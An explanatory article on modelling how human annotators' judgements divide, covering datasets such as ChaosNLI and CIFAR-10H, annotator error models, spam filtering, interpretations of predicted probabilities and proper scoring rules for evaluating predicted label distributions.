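# Predicting distributions of human judgements, and how to score the predictions

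## Human ratings as distributions

When several people judge the same thing, they often disagree. A machine-learning model can learn to predict how their judgements will divide instead of predicting a single verdict. For example, it might predict that 60 people in 100 would call a comment offensive. Research on this problem goes by several names, including learning from disagreement, human label variation and perspectivism. Most of it comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with text, and from computer vision. Much of the difficulty is in scoring the predictions, because researchers can't ask a whole population about every comment and have to judge a prediction about that population by the votes of a few people.

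In natural language inference (NLI), for example, an annotator reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In one pair from SNLI, a widely used collection, the first sentence describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the second reads "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Of the five people who judged this pair for SNLI, three chose entailment and two chose neutral, so SNLI lists it as entailment. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) later asked 100 people to judge the same pair. Fifty chose entailment and fifty chose neutral.

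"Entailment" is the pair's majority label, the judgement that most of the original annotators gave. The label would be the same if all of them had agreed. A model that answers "neutral" gets no credit for this pair, although half of the 100 people gave that answer, while a model that answers "entailment" with complete certainty gets full marks. The label also omits which answer came second and the fact that nobody chose contradiction. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) gives 62% entailment, 25% neutral and 13% contradiction as a typical split among 100 annotators. Ordinary training would use only the label "entailment" from that split.

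In a second SNLI pair, a woman sits on a bench wearing headphones, and annotators judged whether it follows that she is listening to music. The original five again split three to two for entailment, but 93 of the 100 later annotators chose neutral. The five votes were therefore the same for this item, on which people nearly all agree, as for the previous one, which divides them evenly, and the majority label here was one that few of the later annotators chose. If only 7% of a population would choose entailment, five people from it would split three to two in its favour about three times in a thousand. Nie and colleagues looked for close splits, which makes such chance results easier to find, but the two groups of annotators may also have differed in who they were or in how they understood the task.

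### Terms and notation

An item is anything people judge, such as a sentence pair, an image or a comment. An annotator is a person who judges items, also called a rater, labeller, coder or crowd worker. Judgements are nominal when the categories have no order, as with entailment, neutral and contradiction, and ordinal when they lie on a scale, such as 1 to 5.

Four symbols keep the same meaning throughout:

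- **g** is the population distribution for an item: the shares of each judgement that would result if everyone in a stated population judged it.
- **k** is the number of votes that researchers actually collected for the item.
- **ĝ** is the observed distribution: the shares among those k votes.
- **f** is the distribution that a model predicts.

With the categories in the order entailment, neutral, contradiction, the parachute pair has ĝ = (0.6, 0.4, 0) at k = 5 and ĝ = (0.5, 0.5, 0) at k = 100. Both are estimates of g, which nobody observes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works, likewise describes the target of such models as the distribution that the annotator population would produce for the item. The population has to be named because g for the same item may differ among students, crowd workers and doctors.

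A soft label is an observed distribution used as a training target or as the reference for evaluation. A hard label puts all the probability on one category, such as (1, 0, 0) for entailment.

The same counting turns ordinal votes into soft labels. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, give an example from a paraphrase dataset with a scale from −5 to 5. Four annotators compared the questions "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?" and gave ratings of −1, −3, 5 and 4. The soft label puts 0.25 on each of those four values and zero on the other seven. There is no majority label, and the mean, the usual summary for ordinal votes, is 1.25, a mild resemblance that none of the four annotators reported.

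Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. For g it is

H(g) = −Σ g(c) log g(c),

where the sum runs over the categories c and a category with no votes contributes zero. Entropy is zero when everyone agrees and reaches its maximum, log C, when the votes fall evenly over all C categories. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of image datasets with several annotators per image, divides by log C so that the result always lies between 0 and 1. On that scale the 100 votes for the headphones pair have an entropy of 0.23, those for the parachute pair 0.63, and Kohli's 62/25/13 split 0.83.

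Entropy does not depend on which categories share the votes. An even split between entailment and contradiction has the same entropy as an even split between entailment and neutral. This is a real loss on ordinal scales, because entropy does not reflect how far apart the answers are. Answers of 1, 2, 3 and 4 have the same entropy as answers of −3, −1, 4 and 5, though the second set is much more spread out.

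### What a classifier's probabilities mean

A standard neural classifier already outputs a distribution. For each category its last layer computes a score z(c), which can be any real number, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

f(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(j)),

with the sum over all categories j. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Nothing in the formula prevents these numbers from matching the shares of a human vote.

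Ordinary training adjusts a classifier's scores in small steps to lower the cross-entropy −Σ t(c) log f(c), where t is the target distribution and f is the predicted one. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) gives the slope of this loss with respect to each score as f(c) − t(c), so training stops pushing on the scores only when f equals t. With the hard label (1, 0, 0) as the target, the slopes in the example are −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09, and the next step raises the first score and lowers the other two. No finite scores give a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps pushing the first score further above the others. With the target (0.62, 0.25, 0.13), the same scores would hardly move. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) attributes part of the overconfidence of standard classifiers to these targets of zero and one.

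Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, describe this as a mismatch in how people represent the data, since the model can express a distribution but its target is a single point. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, state that a majority label represents the distribution exactly only if every other category has probability zero for that item.

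Classifiers trained on majority labels still spread their probability over several labels on some items, but their softmax outputs are poor evidence of how people would vote. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this with BERT, a language model that they trained separately on five inference datasets. To compare only the spread, they kept the pairs on which BERT's most probable label matched both the original label and a new majority. The cross-entropy between BERT's output and the human votes was 0.37, whereas it would have been 0.03 if the votes had been random draws from BERT's output. The spread also depended more on the dataset than on the item. BERT nearly always divided its probability over several labels on one dataset, but typically put most of it on a single label on SNLI.

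### Collecting enough votes to see the distribution

To compare f with something close to g, researchers need many votes per item. Nie and colleagues' dataset, ChaosNLI, has 100 votes for each of 4,645 items. Of these, 1,532 come from a task in which annotators choose the likelier of two explanations. The other 3,113 are inference pairs, with 1,514 from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI, a similar collection with more kinds of text.

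Nie and colleagues selected only inference pairs whose majority label had received exactly three of the five original votes, so the pairs are close calls, not a random sample. After 100 new votes per pair, the majority label changed for 24.97% of the selected SNLI pairs and 31.77% of the selected MNLI pairs. These changes amount to 3.78% and 5.08% of the full development sets, which have about 10,000 pairs each, if every pair outside the selection is counted as unchanged. Unanimity among five people does not prove consensus. In a pilot, 100 SNLI pairs on which all five had agreed received 50 new votes each, and the new votes had an average entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.80 in the SNLI part of ChaosNLI.

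Quality control is difficult when studying disagreement, because the usual check on crowd workers is whether they agree with each other. Nie and colleagues instead tested every worker on clear items, on which more than 95% of 50 annotators had given the same answer. New workers had to get five easy ones right, then trained on 10 to 12 more. After that, about one item in ten was a hidden test. Anyone whose accuracy fell below 75%, or who missed four tests in a row, could not continue. For the inference pairs, 39.9% of workers failed the entry test and the later checks removed 14.1%.

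This catches people who click at random, but it doesn't show whether workers were careful with the ambiguous items. It also narrows the population, so the g behind ChaosNLI describes only Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who side with the majority when the answer is clear. The instructions also told workers to pick the best category when they felt uncertain, so a hesitant vote counts as much as a firm one.

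The main counterpart in vision is CIFAR-10H, by Peterson and colleagues. They asked 2,571 people to sort 200 images each from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten categories such as cat, dog, ship and truck. They showed an obvious image after every 20 trials and excluded 14 people who did badly on these. That left 511,400 judgements, between 47 and 63 per image. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its images are only 32 by 32 pixels. People rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects, so sharper images would have needed far more judgements to show any variation.

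Even so, people mostly agree on the images in CIFAR-10H. In *Learning from Disagreement*, a survey of NLP and vision, Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues (2021) calculate an average agreement of 0.92 per image and find that the majority vote matches the official label for 99% of images. ChaosNLI, by contrast, consists largely of items that its makers picked because people had disagreed on them.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations typically rely on three to five annotations per item, and that dataset makers commonly merge these into one answer before releasing the data. The datasets below all kept the separate annotations.

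| Dataset | Judgement | Items | Votes per item | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI, inference pairs | nominal, 3 categories | 3,113 | 100 | Nie and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10H, images | nominal, 10 categories | 10,000 | 47 to 63 | Peterson and colleagues |
| Inference pairs from five datasets | slider from −50 to 50 | 496 | 39 on average | Pavlick and Kwiatkowski |
| MultiPICo, irony | nominal, 2 categories | 18,778 | 2 to 21, about 5 on average | Leonardelli and colleagues |
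| Conversational Sarcasm Corpus | ordinal, 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 4 to 6 | Leonardelli and colleagues |
| Paraphrase detection | ordinal, −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | Leonardelli and colleagues |
| LabelMe, scenes | nominal, 8 categories | 10,000 | 1 to 3 | Uma and colleagues |

With three categories, five votes can produce only 21 different observed distributions, while 100 votes can produce 5,151. With five votes, every share is a multiple of 20%, so a judgement that 7% of the population would give appears as either 0% or at least 20%.

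### Where the idea came from

Doubts about the single correct label are older than these datasets. Uma and colleagues describe the established practice, in which two or three experts judge each item and an adjudicator settles their differences to produce a "gold label". Where crowds replaced experts, researchers estimated one hidden true answer from the noisy votes, using statistical methods that go back to Dawid and Skene in 1979. Poesio and Artstein reported in 2005 that people regularly disagree about what a pronoun refers to, and that some of this ambiguity only becomes visible with five or more annotators. A decade later, Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement is useful information rather than noise.

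Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested that claim in 2019. They asked 50 people per sentence pair to mark on a slider how likely the second sentence was, given the first. They reasoned that if disagreement were only noise around one true answer, the marks would form a single bell curve. For each pair, they set ten marks aside and fitted two models to the rest, a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several. The mixture generally predicted the held-out marks at least as well, and for 20% of pairs its second cluster had more than a fifth of the weight. Most pairs had one centre, but Pavlick and Kwiatkowski concluded that an NLI model should have to predict the full distribution of human judgements. CIFAR-10H appeared the same year and ChaosNLI the next.

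The 2021 survey by Uma and colleagues compared training methods across six datasets and found that their ranking depended heavily on how they were scored. Giving up the gold label therefore made it more urgent to agree on evaluation. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation", which many researchers now use. Earlier authors had written of human uncertainty, hard cases, contested labels or inherent disagreement. Plank prefers "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be right, whereas several answers may be plausible at once. The term excludes errors, such as slips of attention, but Plank lists telling errors from variation as an open problem.

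Since 2021, a series of competitions called Learning With Disagreements (LeWiDi) has given researchers shared data to test on. The first covered language and images. The second, in 2023, focused on subjective matters such as hate speech and misogyny, and the third, in 2025, added ordinal scales. Xu and Jurgens find that NLP research has been moving from recovering one true label towards predicting distributions.

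## What the predicted distribution describes

An output of f = (0.6, 0.4) can mean at least four things: the shares of a population that choose each label, one annotator's uncertainty, the model's uncertainty about a single correct answer, or the scatter of people's mistakes around that answer. In *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024) note that NLP researchers have used the same output both to measure a model's confidence and to estimate how people vote, sometimes in words that fit either use. One explanation they quote is that an event with a predicted probability of 70% should occur 70% of the time. The "event" could be a person choosing a label or the model being right.

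Two statements help to distinguish the meanings. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses both to illustrate why annotators disagree. Annotators judge whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive, which is largely a matter of taste. They also judge whether "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" is true, which anyone can look up (it is true). Suppose that 60 of 100 annotators answer "offensive" and 60 of 100 answer "true".

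| Meaning of 60/40 | "You're being ridiculous" | "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of a population | 60% of people would call the remark offensive | 60% of people would get the answer right |
| One annotator's uncertainty | One person leans towards "offensive" | One person half remembers the order of the planets |
| The model's uncertainty about the correct answer | Undefined until someone decides which answer counts as correct | The model is right on about 60% of the claims to which it gives this probability |
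| Scatter of mistakes | 40% of votes are slips that the voters would take back | 40% of votes are wrong |

### Where the meanings come apart

The distribution of people's judgements doesn't show how sure each person is. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022), in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, imagine annotators who are each 51% sure of one label and 49% sure of another. Each votes for the likelier label, so the observed distribution shows complete agreement. Conversely, if 60 people are certain that a remark is offensive and 40 are certain that it isn't, the split is 60/40 even though nobody is unsure.

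Real splits seem closer to this second case. Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five annotators judge each of 225 inference items and rate their confidence from 1 to 6 (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026). Average confidence was 5.39 on items where all five agreed and 4.67 on items that split three to two. Annotators were somewhat less confident on divided items, but most of the division came from people who were fairly confident of different answers.

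The accuracy of a model's uncertainty about the correct answer depends on its record over many items. A model that gives 60% to its answers on 100 claims about the planets, and gets 60 of them right, has accurate probabilities even if every adult knows all 100 answers. To match g, the 60% would have to equal the share of votes for the model's answer on each claim. Baan and colleagues add that ordinary training fits a single rule that turns items into distributions, so the classifier cannot represent uncertainty about its own correctness. Riedler and colleagues compared the output entropy of 13 models that handle both text and images with two measures of human uncertainty, the entropy of the votes and the annotators' lack of confidence. The relation was weak, with a median rank correlation of 0.235 on text items across the two measures.

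### One true label behind the votes

A long-standing alternative to predicting g is to treat disagreement as error and work back to the truth. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a model of this kind for patient records, in which observers make mistakes and nobody knows the patient's true response. The model gives each item one true label c, which occurs with frequency π(c). Each annotator a has a table of error rates e, where e_a(c, v) is the probability that a votes v when the truth is c. If annotators err independently of one another, the probability of each candidate truth, given the votes v_a, is

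P(c | votes) ∝ π(c) Π e_a(c, v_a),

with the product running over the annotators who judged the item.

Neither the true labels nor the error rates are known, so the procedure starts with a guess at the labels, estimates everyone's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until nothing changes. This can do better than a simple vote count. For example, someone who answers "false" to everything is equally likely to vote "false" whatever the truth is, so that person's votes don't affect which label the procedure finds more probable.

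If two categories are equally common and each annotator is right 80% of the time, a three-to-two vote gives the leading answer a probability of 80%. A vote of 60 to 40 gives it odds of 4²⁰ to 1, about a trillion to one. This distribution therefore moves towards certainty as votes are added, whereas the observed distribution ĝ settles at 60/40. Certainty is the right outcome for Venus, but for "You're being ridiculous" it would mean that the remark is offensive as a matter of fact and that the 40 people who disagreed were wrong.

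Even for facts, this version of the model does not explain a 60/40 split well, because 100 independent annotators with 80% accuracy would almost never divide that way. Item response models, which come from the study of examinations, can explain the split by letting items differ in difficulty. In the simplest one, an annotator with ability θ votes correctly on an item of difficulty β with probability 1/(1 + exp(β − θ)). If ability exceeds difficulty by 0.41, this probability is about 60%.

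Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fitted item response models to six crowdsourced datasets without using the known answers. On most of the datasets, the estimated abilities and difficulties closely followed those from models that did use the answers. With two categories, however, the simpler models fit the votes equally well if every inferred answer is reversed, along with the sign of every ability and difficulty. The votes alone therefore can't show whether the crowd is mostly right or mostly wrong. To choose between the two, Wullschleger and colleagues rely on a suitable starting point, the majority vote. They could also check the results against expert answers, but these do not exist for matters of taste.

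### The argument for the population distribution

The case for predicting g instead rests on four premises:

1. The variation is stable, so that asking the same population again would give about the same shares.
2. The variation is not mainly error.
3. The annotators represent a population worth modelling.
4. The people who use the predictions need to know the spread.

All four matter because g is defined by what people would answer, including their mistakes. According to Chew and colleagues, a vote depends on people's shared reading of the item, the annotator's stable departure from that reading, the item's difficulty, the annotator's general habits, and passing influences such as fatigue. Any of these could produce the same 60/40 split.

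### Stability

In the ChaosNLI votes, many splits persisted when researchers asked 100 people instead of five. This supports the premise for the population as a whole, but doesn't establish whether the same individuals would answer the same way again. If everyone in a large population chose "offensive" with a probability of 60% each time, the shares would hardly change from one poll to the next, although many individual answers would.

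*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how consistent individuals are. Four annotators labelled 500 inference pairs from ChaosNLI, with more than one label allowed, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense for its label, without being told who had written it. They upheld 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 89%. This is weaker evidence of consistency than repeating the original task would give, because someone can accept an old explanation and still choose a different label the next time.

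Chew and colleagues reanalysed these judgements to estimate how much the acceptance of an explanation depended on the item, the writer, the judge, and the particular pairing of writer and judge. They argue that the results fit individual truths better than a single shared one, but the estimates don't clearly support this. By their own test, if truths were individual, the variances for writers and pairings should far exceed the variance for items. The estimates were 0.02 for writers, 0.23 for pairings, and 0.94 for items. The largest variance, 1.16, was for judges, which shows that some people were stricter than others but not that they read the items differently. The pairings also include people judging their own explanations, so part of the pairing variance may be self-approval. There were only four annotators, and Chew and colleagues caution that shared shortcuts or training could make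 pairs agree.

The form in which people see an item can change the votes too. Riedler and colleagues took inference items whose first sentence was originally a photo caption and had the same five people judge each item twice, once with the caption and later with the photo. Entropy fell for 63 items and rose for 85, although the photo's extra detail might have been expected to settle disagreements. The average change was too small to distinguish from zero. On average, 48% of an item's votes would have to change to turn the caption's distribution into the photo's, and the majority label changed or disappeared for about half of the items.

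In one case, the caption mentioned a man, a gun and a dog, and five annotators judged whether a hunter was posing with his dog. From the caption, all five chose neutral. From the photo, two chose neutral, two chose contradiction because the man was shooting rather than posing, and one chose entailment. Another item asked whether a dog playing with a football was happy. The annotators split three to two, and each gave the same answer in both versions. Those who chose entailment assumed that a playing dog is most likely happy, while the others thought nobody could tell.

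These figures overstate how easily votes change in general, because Riedler and colleagues chose caption items originally labelled neutral, two-thirds of which had a different label in an earlier dataset of photos. Each person also judged each version only once, so the study can't separate the effect of the photo from the ordinary variation in a person's answers. It does show that g is specific to how an item is presented. A distribution collected from captions poorly predicts how the same people would answer the same question about the photos.

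### Errors and spam

Weber-Genzel and colleagues designed VariErr NLI to separate error from legitimate variation. They count a label as an error for an item if every annotator who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it. By this rule, 129 of the 878 item-label pairs (15%) were errors. Removing them lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, which left much of the variation in place. The average fell to 1.28 under a different rule, which kept only explanations that at least two of the other three annotators accepted.

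One pair shows how much depends on the rule. The first sentence says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second says that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators wrote explanations for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction. The last two later rejected their own explanations, which leaves neutral as the only valid label and counts all the disagreement as error. Yet two other annotators found the argument for contradiction reasonable. People may drop an answer because they see a mistake, or because they have just read better arguments for another view. They may also defend a mistake when they see it again. The 15% is therefore an estimate under one definition, from items on which annotators had already disagreed.

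Deleting rare answers is an unreliable way to remove errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the 878 combinations by how many of the 100 ChaosNLI annotators had chosen the label, fewest first. Of the first 100 combinations, 35 were errors. Chance would have given 15, but deleting all 100 would still have removed mostly valid answers.

Removing careless annotators, or spammers, raises a similar problem. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested three common filters on two datasets that had kept the spammers' answers. In one, 123 people, 19 of whom the dataset's makers had identified as spammers, rated the safety of 350 items. In the other, 40 of the 207 crowd workers who answered a survey were spammers. All three filters tend to penalise dissent because of how they assess annotators. MACE estimates how often each person gives the true answer instead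 of spamming, CrowdTruth scores people by their agreement with others while allowing for ambiguous items, and the third filter uses only average pairwise agreement.

On the safety data, MACE and pairwise agreement identified spammers slightly better than removing nobody, as long as they removed only the lowest-scoring few percent. On the survey, no filter did better than removing nobody. The filters generally lowered the entropy of the remaining votes, and CrowdTruth lowered it most. Fleisig and colleagues found it best to remove fewer than 5% of annotators, because removing more moved the average ratings away from those of the genuine annotators.

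The filters failed partly because they are built on the assumption that spam looks random. Most of the spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always gives the most common answer often agrees with other people, so an agreement filter may keep that person and remove a sincere dissenter. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using other signals, such as the time people spend on the task and test questions with known answers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered had the necessary data, and the spam labels themselves came from quality checks that could be wrong. Still, the results suggest that g can be distorted toward too much agreement before any model is involved.

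### Choosing a population

Baan and colleagues object that a single human distribution is itself a simplification, since a population may contain groups that answer differently. If 90% of one half of a population and 30% of the other half find a remark offensive, g is 60/40, the same as if 60% of each half found it offensive. A model that predicts g perfectly gives the same output in both cases, but in the first case that output describes neither half.

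The annotators may not resemble the people a system will serve, either. VariErr's four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. Riedler and colleagues recruited 22 people, 14 of them from a master's course in computer science, and most of those whose answers they kept were not native English speakers. Such groups can show that disagreement exists, but the share of annotators who chose each label is not an estimate for the general public, and collecting more votes from the same pool would not make it one.

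For checkable facts, the population's distribution may not be worth predicting. The general population might split 60/40 on a factual question about Venus, but astronomers would not. Chew and colleagues note that groups of annotators who seem to have different interpretations may instead be specialists and novices. A teacher might want to know how common a misconception is, but someone asking about Venus wants the correct answer.

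Researchers usually respond by naming the population and collecting enough information about the annotators to predict separate distributions where groups differ. This works for the two halves in the example if the researchers recorded the characteristic that distinguishes them. Whose judgements should count still depends on what the prediction is for.

### Uses of the spread

A website might hide any remark that at least 30% of its readers would find offensive. It can apply this rule to a predicted distribution but not to a majority label, which is "not offensive" whether the minority is 5% or 45%. Most systems must eventually choose one action, and they can do so by applying a threshold to the distribution. People can later change the threshold without collecting new votes.

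For some tasks, the spread of judgements has little use. Plank, who argues for preserving variation, accepts that a single answer makes sense where people largely agree, such as on whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. Dataset makers can also impose one view. Baan and colleagues describe a distinction between asking annotators for their own beliefs and telling them all to apply one prescribed belief. If a company's policy defines what counts as offensive, annotators who depart from it have made mistakes, and predicting the distribution of their labels would reproduce those mistakes.

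Users may also want a warning that the model could be wrong, which g does not provide. A 50/50 prediction might reflect a divided public or an item unfamiliar to the model. Baan and colleagues recommend using the predicted distribution only for human votes and representing the model's uncertainty separately, for instance with a second model that predicts errors or by comparing the outputs of several models. The case for g is strongest when a named population makes subjective judgements and minority answers affect what someone does. It is weak for facts and for rules that an institution has already settled.

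### Predicting each annotator's vote

Some researchers model each annotator instead of the population. Such a model might predict whether annotator 17 would call the remark offensive. Averaging its predictions over the whole population gives g, but individual votes can't be recovered from g. If 60% of people find one remark offensive and 60% find another offensive, the share who object to both could be anything from 20% to 60%. Finding out whether the same people object each time requires linking votes to annotators across items.

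The averaging must use each annotator's vote probabilities rather than their most likely vote. If each of 100 annotators has a 60% chance of voting "offensive", a model that predicts everyone's most likely vote produces a 100/0 split, as in the 51/49 example, when the expected split is 60/40. The model would still predict about 60% of the individual votes correctly, which is the best anyone could do without more information.

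Individual models also need more information, including annotator identities and enough votes from each person to reveal a pattern. For people outside the pool, these models must use known characteristics or fall back on an average. A model of g needs only the counts for each item, so it is the simpler choice for predicting how a public divides, but it is inadequate when a system has to adapt to a particular person.

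### Asking annotators for probabilities

A vote doesn't record how sure the annotator was, so Collins and colleagues asked people for probabilities. They used 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, mostly ones on which the CIFAR-10H annotators had disagreed. Each participant named the most likely category and gave it a probability, could do the same for a second category, and marked any that were definitely wrong. If someone gave 70% to truck and 20% to automobile, the researchers spread the remaining 10% over the categories that person had not ruled out. Each image's soft label is the average of its participants' distributions.

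About six people judged each image, compared with 51 for CIFAR-10H. The two sets of soft labels were similar, with a correlation of 0.60 between their entropies. Classifiers trained on them also performed about equally well. Their cross-entropy against held-out CIFAR-10H labels (lower is better) was 1.37 with the six people's probabilities and 1.33 with the 51 people's votes. Training on hard labels gave 2.03.

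Collecting probabilities instead of votes requires fewer people, because probabilities vary less from person to person. If everyone would report 60/40 for a blurry image, one report is as informative as a hundred. But if 60% of people are certain of one answer and 40% are certain of the other, each report is equivalent to a vote, and the method requires just as many people. It should therefore help more with hard-to-see images than with matters of taste on which people hold firm views.

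An average of probabilities is also not quite an estimate of g. The 51/49 annotators' probabilities average to 51/49, but their votes are unanimous. The average would match the vote shares if unsure people chose their votes at random, using their own probabilities. Collins and colleagues also asked participants to consider how 100 other crowd workers might respond, so the reported numbers may mix personal doubt with a forecast of how the population would respond.

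The method does not save working time either. Participants took a median of 32 seconds per image, against about 1.8 seconds for a CIFAR-10H vote. Six participants therefore spent a total of 192 seconds on an image, while 51 voters would have needed about 92. Collins and colleagues suggest that having fewer annotators spend longer on each image is most attractive where annotators are scarce, as in medicine, but they tested this only with crowd workers sorting images into ten everyday categories.

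## Proper scoring rules for predicted ratings

Nobody observes g, but researchers can score a prediction of it against a single vote. A scoring rule S(f, y) assigns a penalty to the prediction f when the vote is y. Weather forecasters have the same problem, since someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain sees only a wet day or a dry one. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Glenn Brier, in a 1950 paper, was the first to look for a scoring rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit.

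Suppose that researchers pick an annotator at random from the population. That person votes for category c with probability g(c), so the vote is a random outcome with distribution g, even if every individual is certain of their own answer. The expected penalty for the prediction f is

S(f, g) = Σ g(c) S(f, c).

A scoring rule is proper if S(g, g) ≤ S(f, g) for every f and g, which means that no prediction has a lower expected penalty than the population distribution. It is strictly proper if every other prediction has a higher expected penalty. Some papers, including *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), reverse the sign and treat scores as rewards. All the scores below are penalties, so lower is better.

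### An item with two answers

Suppose that 70% of a population would call a remark offensive. There are only two possible answers, so the share answering "offensive" is enough to describe each distribution. The true share is g = 0.7, and the predicted share is f. The vote y is 1 for "offensive" and 0 for "not offensive".

The Brier score is the squared error (f − y)². Its expected value is

0.7(1 − f)² + 0.3f² = 0.21 + (f − 0.7)²,

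which is lowest at f = 0.7. The log score is −log f if the vote is "offensive" and −log(1 − f) if it is not, with natural logarithms here and below. Its expected value, −0.7 log f − 0.3 log(1 − f), has a slope of zero only at f = 0.7. Both rules are strictly proper.

| Prediction f | Squared error (Brier) | Log score | Absolute error | Share of votes that differ from the predicted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
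| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 (label chosen by coin toss) |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Unlike squared error, absolute error is improper. When the true share is 70%, its expected value falls steadily as f rises, so a model gets a better expected score by predicting 100% than by predicting 70%. Gneiting and Raftery warn about an equivalent rule, in which a forecast's score is the probability it gave to the outcome. The last column is the ordinary error rate, measured against individual votes. It is proper but not strictly proper, because every prediction above 0.5 leads to the same label and the same score.

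### Averaging over several votes

Suppose that an item has k votes, of which n(c) fall in category c. The average penalty over those votes is

(1/k) Σ n(c) S(f, c) = Σ ĝ(c) S(f, c) = S(f, ĝ).

Scoring the votes one at a time and averaging therefore gives the same score as scoring the prediction once against the soft label. The expected value of ĝ(c) is g(c), so the expected value of the average is S(f, g) for any k. Predicting f = g has the lowest expected score even when each item has only one vote. Extra votes reduce the noise in the average without changing which prediction is best.

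On a single sample, a wrong prediction can score better than the correct one. If four of five annotators call the remark offensive, the average squared error is 0.17 for the correct prediction of 0.7 and 0.16 for a prediction of 0.8. Over repeated samples the averages would be 0.21 and 0.22, a difference too small to see without many items.

The argument assumes that the number of votes does not depend on how people voted. Some projects ask for a third vote only when the first two disagree. With g = 0.7, the observed share under that procedure averages 0.728, so averaging within each item first slightly favours predictions that are too high. Weighting every vote in the dataset equally avoids this, because the expected penalty for each new vote is still S(f, g). However, items with more votes then have more influence.

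### From scores to distances

Even a perfect prediction gets a positive score on a divided item, because no single prediction can match votes that differ. The unavoidable part of the score is S(g, g), which Waghmare and Ziegel call the entropy of the scoring rule. For a set of votes, the corresponding term is S(ĝ, ĝ). Subtracting it from the score leaves a measure of how far the prediction is from the votes.

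For the log score, the average over the votes is the cross-entropy with ĝ as the target, and the entropy term is the ordinary entropy H(ĝ). The difference is

Σ ĝ(c) log(ĝ(c)/f(c)),

the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the votes to the prediction.

With more than two categories, the Brier score for a vote y adds up the squared errors over all of them:

S(f, y) = Σ (f(c) − 1{c = y})² = 1 − 2f(y) + Σ f(c)²,

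where 1{c = y} is 1 for the category that received the vote and 0 for the others. For an item with two answers, this is twice the squared error in the table. Averaging over the votes gives 1 − 2Σ ĝ(c)f(c) + Σ f(c)², which rearranges to

Σ (f(c) − ĝ(c))² + 1 − Σ ĝ(c)².

The last two terms together form the entropy term, which equals the chance that two votes drawn at random from ĝ, with replacement, differ. Subtracting it leaves the squared distance between the prediction and ĝ.

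In the parachute example, the original five votes gave ĝ = (0.6, 0.4, 0). A prediction of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) has an average log score of 0.78, of which 0.67 is entropy and 0.11 is divergence. Its Brier score is 0.50, of which 0.48 comes from the split in the votes and 0.02 from the squared distance between the prediction and ĝ.

The entropy term depends only on the votes, so subtracting it changes every model's score by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. A perfect model still usually has a nonzero score, because ĝ usually differs from g. Some familiar distances, such as total variation distance, do not come from a proper scoring rule in this way.

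### Ordered ratings

On an ordinal scale, some mistakes are larger than others. Suppose someone rates a comment 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. A model that puts all its probability on 3 and a model that puts it all on 1 both get a Brier score of 2, although the first missed by one step and the second by three.

The ranked probability score compares cumulative probabilities instead. If F(j) is the predicted probability of a rating of j or lower, the score on a scale from 1 to C is

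RPS(f, y) = Σ (F(j) − 1{y ≤ j})², with j running from 1 to C − 1.

For a vote of 4, the four indicator values are 0, 0, 0 and 1. A prediction that puts all its probability on 3 has cumulative probabilities of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which differ from the indicators at one position, so its score is 1. A prediction that puts it all on 1 has cumulative probabilities of 1, 1, 1 and 1 and scores 3. When all the probability is on one rating, the score is the number of steps between that rating and the vote.

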